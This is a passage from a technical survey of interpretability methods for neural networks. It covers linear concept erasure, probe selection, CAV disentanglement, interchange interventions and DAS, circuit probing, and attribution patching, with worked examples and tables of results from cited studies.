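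*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) solved part of this problem by replacing the trained probe with a formula. A linear probe can't beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for both values of the nuisance. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a yes-or-no nuisance, it removes a single direction, so the activations don't collapse over many rounds.

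However, that direction still contains some of the target if the two are correlated. Let h = T·u + N·v, with T and N equal to 1 or −1 and balanced. The difference between the average activations for N = 1 and N = −1 is 2(v + r·u). Setting v + r·u to zero amounts to replacing v with −r·u, and all that remains is a multiple of T − rN. Removing the difference among examples with the same value of T works better, because that difference is 2v and contains no part of u. With r = 0.8, the two methods leave these scores:

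| T | N | After erasing the overall difference | After erasing the within-class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

In the third column, the average score is zero for both values of N, so no linear probe can predict N. But with T held at 1, changing N from −1 to 1 lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.2, a sensitivity of −0.8, even though the original activations would have allowed a probe unaffected by N.

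He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a researcher generally has to choose between hiding the nuisance from the score overall and hiding it within each target class. Suppose the average score depends only on the target, and is m₁ for the positive class and m₀ for the negative class. The average score when the nuisance is present then differs from the average when it is absent by β(m₁ − m₀), where β is how much more common the positive class is when the nuisance is present. This difference is zero only if the target and nuisance are unrelated or the score carries no linear signal about the target.

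The within-class version is the right choice for a probe that should measure only the target. In the last column of the table, a probe for N still has an AUROC of 0.9 because N can be guessed from T, which He et al. call imputation. The useful check is instead whether N can be predicted among examples with the same T.

A within-class version of LEACE was developed and tested on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and the presence of a chest tube as the nuisance attribute. Ordinary LEACE had reduced the accuracy of linear probes for collapsed lung, and the within-class version restored most of the lost accuracy. The guarantees of both versions hold only for linear probes and only on the data used to fit the erasure.

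Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the target by making the eraser preserve the target's covariance with the activations. But they also proved that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear probe refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after either one. In the example above, their method would still leave a multiple of T − 0.8N. The method can still help when the probe has a penalty or when the later layers of the network stay fixed.

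### Choosing probes on conflict cases

Klein's erased probes used the within-class method. Klein also tested an easier remedy, choosing among ordinary probes by their conflict AUROC on development data instead of their overall AUROC. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. The figures below are nuisance sensitivities for probes trained at 90% correlation, averaged over three training samples, with Qwen listed first and Gemma second.

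| Target / nuisance | Chosen by overall AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Conflict selection lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012, and by at most 0.007 with erased probes included. These losses are small relative to the large reduction in sensitivity, but a service probe that moves by a third of the class gap when only the food changes is still a poor measure of service. One possible reason for the remaining sensitivity is that the within-class difference depends on rare combinations. At 90% correlation, a training sample of 2,000 contains only about 100 reviews with good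 service and bad food.

The conflict AUROC alone is not an adequate measure of a probe's quality. Target and nuisance always disagree in conflict cases, so a probe that detected only the absence of the nuisance would score perfectly. Choosing the probe with the least leakage was less reliable, and in the negation setting it slightly raised sensitivity.

### Separating beards from neckties

Two CAVs can overlap because of the network or because of the dataset, and the correct repair depends on the cause. Suppose the network stores two attributes with equal strength along perpendicular directions u and v, but the attributes have a correlation of 0.5 in the dataset. CAVs based on class averages then point along u + 0.5v and v + 0.5u, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 even though u and v are perpendicular.

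Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found such overlaps in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The researchers trained all the CAVs together and added a penalty for any pair that wasn't perpendicular. With a moderate penalty, the CAVs became perpendicular and their average AUROC rose slightly, but a large penalty made it fall sharply.

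In a generative model used to edit images, adding the ordinary necktie CAV also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted CAV added only the necktie. In another test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to rely on it. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp CAV considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, but removing the adjusted one worked well on images with and without timestamps.

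These cases are favourable because the researchers had reason to attribute the overlap to the dataset. In the example with u and v, rotating the two CAVs apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers u and v exactly. But if u and v are only 60 degrees apart, the correct readouts are 120 degrees apart, since each has to be perpendicular to the other attribute's stored direction. Making the CAVs perpendicular then only reduces sensitivity to the other attribute from 0.5 to 0.27, so perpendicular CAVs are not evidence that each one measures only its own attribute.

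### Whether steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues also used their generated sentences, each labelled for four concepts, to compare linear probes with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the sparse feature that correlated most strongly with it. Probes recovered the concepts better than these features until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. A variant of sparse autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of activations was less accurate than probes at low correlations, but its scores stayed steady even when the correlation was perfect.

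Most sparse features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy.

By these measures the features looked well separated, so Mueller and colleagues expected steering one to change only its own concept. To test this, they set the best feature for a concept to five times its maximum normal value and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At a ratio of 0.3, each unrelated concept value moves roughly 40% as far as the intended one.

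The pattern of these side effects was similar at training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, so training correlation doesn't explain them. Interactions between features don't explain them either, because the effect of steering two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can thus act independently even though each changes several concepts.

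The size of the side effects is less certain than their existence. Mueller and colleagues steered at five times the maximum activation, which is far outside the normal range, and their final-layer probes could respond to more than one concept, though the training data was uncorrelated. They also steered sparse features rather than probe directions, so the result doesn't show how selective steering with a good probe would be.

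### Estimating all concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that the mistake is to probe for one concept at a time. If a medical classifier relies on a patient's sex, separate probes may also find income and body mass index, because these are correlated with sex. ICON asks what share of a layer's variance each concept explains given all the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. It has two steps:

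1. PLS combines the concepts and the outcome into components that are uncorrelated with one another and account for much of the layer's variance.
2. ICON divides each component's variance among the concepts, starting with the strongest contributor, which also receives any variance that it shares with the others.

The result includes the share that none of the named concepts explains. A large unexplained share suggests that an important concept is missing or that the layer stores a concept nonlinearly.

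To test against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated images from 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the network's activations. They measured error as the proportion of importance that was misassigned. In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each layer. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones increased 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

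A second test used a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without microscope-lens artifacts. Rane and colleagues added the artifact to the audit images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across the audits. ICON assigned it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe's figure reached 12%. The classifier was the same in every audit, so the increase in the probe's figure came from the audit data.

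ICON's rule gives shared variance to the strongest contributor, a convention that can be wrong. Suppose T and N have a correlation of 0.8. If a layer stores only T, then N alone explains 64% of the variance, and the rule correctly assigns all of it to T. If the layer stores T + N, each factor alone explains 90%. The rule then gives 90% to one and 10% to the other, and which factor gets the larger share depends on a tiny difference in the estimated weights. ICON also summarizes a whole dataset, so it can help a researcher choose a target but doesn't score individual texts.

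### When a classifier may use correlates

A probe used only as a classifier doesn't need to measure a single concept, as long as the correlation between the attributes stays the same and only the overall error rate matters. Under those conditions, if mentions of good food help predict good service, ignoring them wastes information.

A small calculation shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose a probe's reading of T averages 1 when T is 1 and −1 when T is −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and N is known exactly. A clean classifier, which ignores N, labels a case positive if the reading is above 0. If N matches T in 90% of the training data, the most accurate classifier uses a cut-off of about −1.1 when N is 1 and +1.1 when N is −1.

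| Share of cases in which N matches T | Clean classifier | Classifier that uses N |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% | 84% | 51% |

The classifier that uses N is better only if the two attributes match in at least 73% of cases. Even if the overall correlation never changes, this classifier is right in just 46% of the cases where they disagree. Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score that measures the proportion by which a classifier's accuracy on these cases falls short of a clean classifier's, which here is 0.45.

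Klein found a real example of this failure in probes for toxic online comments. In the training data, toxicity was correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on data with the same correlation, but their conflict AUROC was below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. A moderator who used such a probe would remove many harmless comments about particular groups, even if its average accuracy were high.

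Repairing this probe also lowered its accuracy more, because much of that accuracy came from the nuisance attribute. Choosing the probe by conflict AUROC, with erased probes among the candidates, reduced the sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 in Qwen but lowered the AUROC by 0.034.

The reply also fails when someone uses the score to measure change. If a restaurant hires a better chef and its average score on a service probe goes up, the owner may conclude that the waiters have improved. The probe's accuracy on last year's reviews doesn't support that conclusion, because it depended on a relationship between food and service that the new chef has changed.

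## Testing candidate variables by intervention

Better data can stop a probe from tracking the wrong attribute, but researchers can often train accurate probes for several different variables on the same activations. To find out which of these variables the network computes with, they change the activations and compare the new output with the output they would expect if the network used each variable.

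### Ablation and patching

An ablation removes part of the network's computation. The researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, then runs the remaining layers as usual. It is also possible to remove only the component along one direction. If w is a unit vector, the new activation is

h − (w·h)w.

If performance drops, the network needed something that the ablation removed. But the drop doesn't show what that was, and later layers may also fail because they don't normally receive a zero there.

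Patching avoids the second problem by using values that the network itself produces. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a base input, copies part of the activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied part affects the prediction. Each patch requires a separate run, so in large networks researchers often use attribution to estimate the effects of patches quickly.

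Patching a whole activation helps find where information matters, but it copies every variable in that activation. To choose between candidate variables, a researcher needs a test in which those variables predict different outputs.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and in a hypothesised algorithm. Researchers call the algorithm a causal model, and it is usually a short program with named intermediate variables. The test has four steps:

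1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set the candidate variable to the value it has on the source input. Record the output.
3. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the part of the source activation that supposedly holds the variable. Record the output.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which an intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that an IIA of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

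Intervention can distinguish between a and d as candidate variables in the earlier example of a network that stores only d = a − b. Suppose the network outputs d, the base input has a = 1 and b = 0.1, and the source input has a = 2 and b = 1.5. If the network stored a separately, swapping in the source value of a would give 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. Because the network stores only d, we can only swap d, and the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, as the algorithm with d as its variable predicts.

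The test also requires some input pairs for which the rival variables lead to clearly different outputs. If b were 0.2 in the source, the two predictions would be 1.9 and 1.8, and a researcher could easily mistake one for the other.

In Othello, an interchange between two positions could distinguish a disc's colour from its ownership, but flipping a disc within a single position couldn't. Suppose a disc is black in a source position with black to move, and white is to move in the base position. Copying the disc's colour should make the base disc black, while copying its owner, "mine", should make it white, so the two candidates predict different legal moves.

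### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over many entries of an activation, so the researcher also has to find which part to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as patching in a transformed basis. In the usual version, the transformation is a rotation:

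1. Choose a layer, a token position, a causal model and a number of dimensions, k, for the candidate variable.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the causal model's.
5. Adjust R to make the causal model's output more likely, and repeat over many pairs while the network's own weights stay fixed.
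6. Measure IIA.

With k = 1, this amounts to finding a unit vector w for which the patched activation is

h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w.

A linear probe learns a similar vector, but its training labels are values of the variable. DAS trains on the outputs that should follow a swap, so a variable that can be read but doesn't affect the output can't score well.

A variable can get a perfect IIA even when the network stores its factors separately. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two things are equal, and lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of two words. The entailment representation could be split into representations of the individual words' identities, but the equality representation couldn't be split into its two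 entities. Swapping a subspace that holds both words also swaps the relation between them, so entailment gets a perfect score. A researcher who finds a high IIA for a fused variable should therefore also look for its factors inside the same subspace.

### Four explanations of one task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used DAS to compare rival variables in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount was between two prices, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They proposed four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

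- One checks whether the amount is above the lower bound and stores the answer.
- Another stores the answers to two checks, one for each bound.
- A third stores the midpoint of the bounds, then compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- The last stores the pair of bounds.

All four always give the right answer, so Alpaca's ordinary outputs can't distinguish them, but swaps can. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and an amount of 3.00, and the source prompt has bounds of 4.00 and 9.00 and an amount of 5.00. The correct answer to both is yes.

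| Variable swapped | Base value | Source value | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount is above the lower bound | True | True | Yes |
| Midpoint | 4.00 | 6.50 | No |
| Pair of bounds | 2.00, 6.00 | 4.00, 9.00 | No |

Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to guess k. Wu and colleagues developed a version, Boundless DAS, that learns k. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much of the source value to copy into each rotated coordinate, and training gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1.

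For the two causal models based on boundary checks, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached or exceeded Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. For the midpoint and the pair of bounds, it peaked at around 0.72. With random rotations, IIA was about 0.50 for the boundary checks and 0.60 for the other two variables. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the amount against each bound. The one-check and two-check models are compatible because the two-check model includes the one-check model's variable.

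The midpoint and the pair of bounds still scored about halfway between their random baseline and 0.85. Some overlap is likely because changing the bounds often changes the result of a boundary check too. The finding also covers only the tokens from the first digit of the amount onwards, in seven of the 32 layers. Alpaca has to represent the bounds somewhere before it can compare the amount with them, so they may well be the right probe target at their own tokens.

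### Amnesic probing

DAS requires a complete algorithm, which is rarely available for a task such as predicting the next word, but amnesic probing requires only a variable. The researcher erases all linearly decodable information about that variable from the activations, for example with LEACE, then runs the remaining layers. If performance drops, the researcher concludes that the network uses the variable.

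But erasure can damage other variables here too, and results from small arithmetic networks show how this can point to the wrong target.

### Circuit probing

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) proposed circuit probing, a method that looks for a variable in the network's weights. It searches an attention or MLP block for a set of neurons whose output, taken alone, falls into one cluster for each value of the variable, as it should if those neurons compute the variable.

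Each neuron in the block gets a mask value that will end up as 0 (removed) or 1 (kept), while the network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so during training the mask value is sigmoid(βs), where s is learned and β is raised after each pass through the data. As β grows, the mask values approach 0 or 1.

The clustering loss compares the masked block's output for each example in a batch with its outputs for all the others. Training increases the share of similarity that comes from examples with the same value of the variable, so the outputs cluster by value. Training also penalises the number of neurons kept, which favours small circuits.

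Lepori and colleagues pick one of the circuit's output vectors at random for each value of the variable, and label every held-out example with the value whose vector is nearest to the example's output. High accuracy means that the circuit's outputs are clustered by the variable's value. They then ablate the circuit and measure the network's performance on its original task.

Their first network was a one-layer transformer that computed a² − b² modulo 113, for a and b between 0 and 112. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could subtract two squares or multiply a sum by a difference. The table shows results for its attention block, in percent. The last two rows show the network's accuracy, which was 100% beforehand, after each intervention.

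| Test | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probe accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundless DAS, IIA | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Task accuracy, circuit ablated | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Task accuracy, variable erased | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

All the probes and DAS indicate that the network subtracts squares. Circuit probing kept no neurons for a + b or a − b, so ablating the circuit changed nothing. When trained further, the network learned to compute a² faster than one trained from scratch but learned a + b more slowly, which supports the same conclusion.

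Only amnesic probing gave an ambiguous result, because erasing a + b reduced accuracy to 35% even though no probe could find the sum. This is likely because the sum has 113 possible values, which lets LEACE remove up to 112 directions from an activation with 128 entries, even if the differences it removes are only sampling noise.

### A readable variable that the network doesn't need

The tests gave different results for a network trained to compute a² + b modulo 113, a task that requires a² and b but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes both decoded b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b², close to its chance level of 50%. Amnesic probing lowered the network's accuracy throughout training, which wrongly suggested that b² was causal, although the effect was notably smaller by the end.

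The probes succeeded because b² can be read from the identity of b. Modulo 113, 2 and 111 both square to 4. If the network has a roughly separate direction for each value of b, a linear probe can detect "b² = 4" by adding the directions for 2 and 111. The probe could learn random labels for the values of b in the same way, so Hewitt and Liang's control tasks should detect this kind of false positive.

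Circuit probing is stricter because it has only one example vector for each value of b². If the example for 4 comes from an input with b = 2, other inputs with b = 2 will be near it, but inputs with b = 111 will be near it only if the circuit maps both numbers to the same place, as it would if it computed the square. A circuit that only identifies b gets about half of the cases right, so chance is 50%.

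The linear probe succeeded and amnesic probing failed because the network represents b, and b² is a function of b. LEACE erases b² by equalising the average activations for all its values. This also alters the representation of b, which the network does need. When a target is a function of another variable the network uses, a drop in performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the target itself.

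Ablating the circuit for b² also destroyed performance, so the causal test in circuit probing would have been misleading by itself. Lepori and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, since the circuit had already failed the clustering test and the effect of removing it was hard to predict. That is reasonable, but it means that a stricter decoding test, rather than the intervention, correctly ruled out b². The successful circuits in the a² − b² network contained about 53% of the parameters, and removing half of a small block could easily cause failure whatever those parameters compute. DAS correctly never found b² to be causal, using intervention alone.

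The choice of test also affected when the network appeared to learn a². The network memorised its training examples long before its accuracy on new examples became near-perfect, around epoch 17,500. A linear probe could read a² almost from the start. The circuit probe's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when the network's accuracy on new examples was only beginning to rise quickly. The importance of a² as measured by DAS also increased during training. The linear probe probably succeeded early by detecting the identity of a, because the network hadn't yet learned to square it.

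### Shared variables and grammatical number

Ablating circuits can also show whether a network reuses a variable. Lepori and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that both required *a* modulo 29. One also required *b* modulo 31, and the other *c* modulo 23. The table gives accuracy after each intervention.

| Intervention | Task with b | Task with c |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit for a, found on the b task | 3.7% | 3.7% |
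| Ablate the circuit for b | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Ablate the circuit for c | 48% | 4.8% |
| Erase b | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Erase c | 3.7% | 4.5% |

The circuit results suggest that the network has one computation for a and partly separate ones for b and c. Amnesic probing showed no such structure. Nonlinear probes could decode whichever variable the current task didn't need, while linear and circuit probes couldn't.

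Circuit probing also works on at least some language models. In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues looked for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which determines whether the next verb should be "is" or "are". A linear probe could read number from early in the network onwards. Circuit probing narrowed down where the model uses it, because ablating a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 reduced performance the most. Ablating equally large random sets of neurons did no harm. In GPT-2 Medium, no single circuit had a substantial effect on verb agreement, possibly because several blocks compute the number redundantly. Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing can show that a network computes a variable but can't rule it out.

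### How well the search methods do

Whether IIA is high depends on the search method as well as the variable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that locate given variables in language models. For each variable, it supplies a causal model and fixed pairs of inputs, excluding pairs where the language model answers either input incorrectly.

The multiple-choice questions show how to design pairs that separate two targets. A model might represent the correct answer by its position in the list or by its letter. With the usual labels, the third answer is always C, so a swap can't distinguish position from letter. The benchmark therefore also includes source questions with random letters. If a swap transfers the position, the model should give the letter at that position in the base question. If it transfers the letter, the model should give the letter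 from the source question, even if that letter doesn't appear in the base question.

The next table shows IIA for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Three of the methods learn which features to swap but not the features themselves, which are neurons (the entries of the activation), principal components or sparse features.

| Method | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
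|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) | 54 (61) |
| Neurons | 57 (66) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) | 52 (61) |
| Principal components | 65 (76) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) | 51 (57) |
| Sparse features | 56 (66) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) | 51 (55) |
| Whole activation | 49 (69) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) | 48 (53) |

DAS generally did best, which Mueller and colleagues consider unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the causal model to learn its features. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons, so a researcher can't assume that they will include a suitable target.

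The carry variable was the weakest candidate. In one test, the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Copying the source's carry value into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method did this reliably in Llama, and the results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. The evidence that Llama represents numbers on circles makes the first explanation plausible, since a network that adds angles on a circle of period 100 can get the tens digit of a sum without a separate carry. The carry seems a natural target because people learn column addition at school, which is not evidence that a language model uses it.

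### Readable but inert, influential but hard to read

Two recent studies compared probing and interventions on the same activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and gives its answer from an extra token called CLS. Each image contained one to ten objects, and the network's accuracy was 100%.

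The interventions used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and another with only A. Tokens were copied between the two runs, one layer at a time, to see whether the answer changed. Linear probes for the total count were also trained on tokens from object patches, background patches and CLS.

| Tokens | Layers | Probe for the total count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | Middle | Weak | Answer changes to the source's count |
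| Object A | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Around 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Answer changes to the source's count |

In the middle layers, copying object A's token from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, which is odd because A is present in both images. Huang and Chang conclude that a token can influence the answer while carrying little decodable information about the count.

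Another explanation is that the total count was the wrong target. When the source image had three or four objects and the base had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3 or 4. The token may have encoded something like "there is at least one other object". If so, a probe for the presence of other objects might do well even though a probe for the total would do poorly. Huang and Chang didn't test this, but strong intervention effects combined with a weak probe are a good reason to look for a different target.

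A simpler explanation for the inert CLS token in the middle layers is that later attention layers may still be writing the count into it. They would then overwrite whatever the researcher copied there, as happens with single-layer edits to Othello-GPT's board representation. A failed patch at one layer therefore doesn't rule out a variable that the network recomputes.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level state and a low-level state. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, they trained probes to predict whether the digit in a cell conflicts with another in its row, column or box. They then replaced each state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle.

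| Measurement at the final step | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for row conflicts | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Change in correct cells after patching | −66.7 points | −0.1 points |

The probe scores are nearly the same, but only the high-level state carries the solution at that step. In mazes, patching gave the opposite result for most of the computation. Replacing the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

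Rodrigues and Kang also removed individual probe directions. This changed performance very little, and no more than removing random directions did. They conclude that linearly decodable information is not necessarily causally relevant.

The experiment shows that the network doesn't depend on those particular directions, but it is weak evidence that the network ignores conflicts. Each state has 512 dimensions at every cell, and probes trained for the same target with different random seeds averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Removing one probe's direction leaves about 70% of the length of another's, so the other probe could probably still read the variable. Amnesic probing would have erased all the linear information about the variable, at the risk of damaging other variables.

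The probe directions for row, column and box conflicts had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another, so the network may represent a single variable for whether a digit conflicts with anything. That variable is another possible probe target. But the labels are probably also correlated, since a wrong digit often breaks more than one rule, and this could make the directions similar even if the network kept the conflicts separate.

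Sparse features had a measurable effect, but the ones that looked most important mattered little more than random ones. Removing the 50 features with the largest activations lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. Comparisons with random features or directions are useful because, without one, the 3.6-point drop could have been mistaken for evidence that the researchers had found the network's key variables.

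### Dormant pathways

Interventions can also give false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. The patch may activate a "dormant parallel pathway", which can affect the output but is usually inactive.

Suppose a layer has three units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit contains x but isn't connected to the output, the second is connected but always zero, and only the third carries x to the output.

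Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, using a source input with the value x′. The units become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The intervention works perfectly although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch has used the first unit to detect x and the second to alter the output. An ablation gives the same false impression, since removing the component along this direction changes the output to zero.

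Rejecting every direction that includes a disconnected unit would be too strict a way to exclude such cases. The activations in this example vary along (1, 0, 1)/√2, which includes the disconnected first unit, yet patching along that direction gives (x′, 0, x′), exactly what the network would produce for x′. Networks often store information in places that later layers don't read, so a direction can include a disconnected unit and still be a fair description of how the network represents a variable.

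A better check is whether the patched activation resembles one the network could have produced. The misleading patch fails this check because it makes the second unit nonzero, which never happens on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence a researcher needs before trusting a patched subspace, but they don't reject subspace patching. In this example, the damage to the choice of target is limited because the patch correctly identifies x as the variable that determines the output, even though it finds the wrong direction.

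### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A more general objection concerns the rotation in DAS. The definition of an interchange intervention allows any invertible map from activations to variables, including a nonlinear one. Without further restrictions on the map, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can achieve a perfect IIA.

A researcher might want to show that the network that computes a² − b² does so by multiplying a + b by a − b. For each base input and each new value of a + b, the map needs to supply an activation from which the later layers produce the predicted answer. Activation space contains infinitely many points that no real input reaches, so the map can assign a suitable one to every combination, like a lookup table. This requires only that different inputs have different activations and that the later layers can produce every answer from some activation. The algorithm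 would then have an IIA of 100%, although it scored 1% with a rotation.

A flexible map can itself perform the computation that the researcher claims to have found in the network, just as an MLP probe can multiply two factors that the network stores separately. Testing on new inputs would expose a map that is only a lookup table, but a flexible map might learn the rule and still pass.

Restricting the map to rotations makes a high score more informative, but a rotation of Alpaca's activations still has 16.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran DAS on the token just before the amount, where the model can't yet have compared the amount with the bounds. Because the map is restricted to rotations, it will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, as Llama may store the carry.

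## Finding the target with attribution and circuit graphs

Interchange interventions can test a candidate variable, but the researcher has to think of that variable first. One way to find candidates is to start from a number the network computes, such as the score of an output token, and work backwards to the earlier quantities that contributed to it. How these quantities combine can indicate whether a later layer uses two factors separately, their difference or their product.

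### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a way to estimate the effect of every possible patch without a separate run for each one. Let x be an activation, such as the output of one attention head, and let m be the number of interest. Copying x from a source run into a base run changes m by approximately

Δm ≈ (x_source − x_base) · ∂m/∂x.

The gradient ∂m/∂x is the rate at which m changes with each entry of x. The researcher computes it on the base run. One run on each input and one backward pass to compute the gradients are enough for every activation in the network.

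In Nanda's example, the source is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The base ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so it should continue with "John". The number m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

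The formula treats the network as linear between the two activations. According to Nanda, this approximation works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses, which the researcher then checks with real patches.

### Gradients of a difference and a product

Suppose a later unit takes two factors as input, a = 2 and b = 3. The last two columns of the table show each factor multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the output would fall if that factor were zero.

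| Unit computes | Output | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| ab | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

For the difference a − b, the gradients with respect to a and b are equal and opposite. This is true of any function of a − b, however nonlinear, because raising a by a small amount has the same effect as lowering b by that amount. Conversely, if the gradients are equal and opposite at every input, the unit depends only on a − b, which is then the natural probe target. Checking a single input isn't enough, because the product ab also has equal and opposite gradients when a = 2 and b = −2.

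For the product, the credits add up to 12 although the output is 6. Each factor gets credit for the whole output, since setting either one to zero would remove all of it. Each factor's gradient also changes with the other factor. If b rises from 3 to 5, so does the gradient for a. Other nonlinear combinations have changing gradients too, so this pattern suggests a product but doesn't prove it.

Changing the factors separately and then together is a more direct check. Raising a from 2 to 4 increases the product by 6, and raising b from 3 to 5 increases it by 4. Raising both increases it by 14, which is 4 more than the two separate increases combined. The extra 4 is the interaction between the factors, which would be zero for a − b. Attribution patching misses this interaction because it estimates the effect of each change with everything else held fixed.

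To run these checks, the researcher has to know what a and b are and find a place in the network where they are still separate. Sparse features can help with both.

### Building a graph from sparse features

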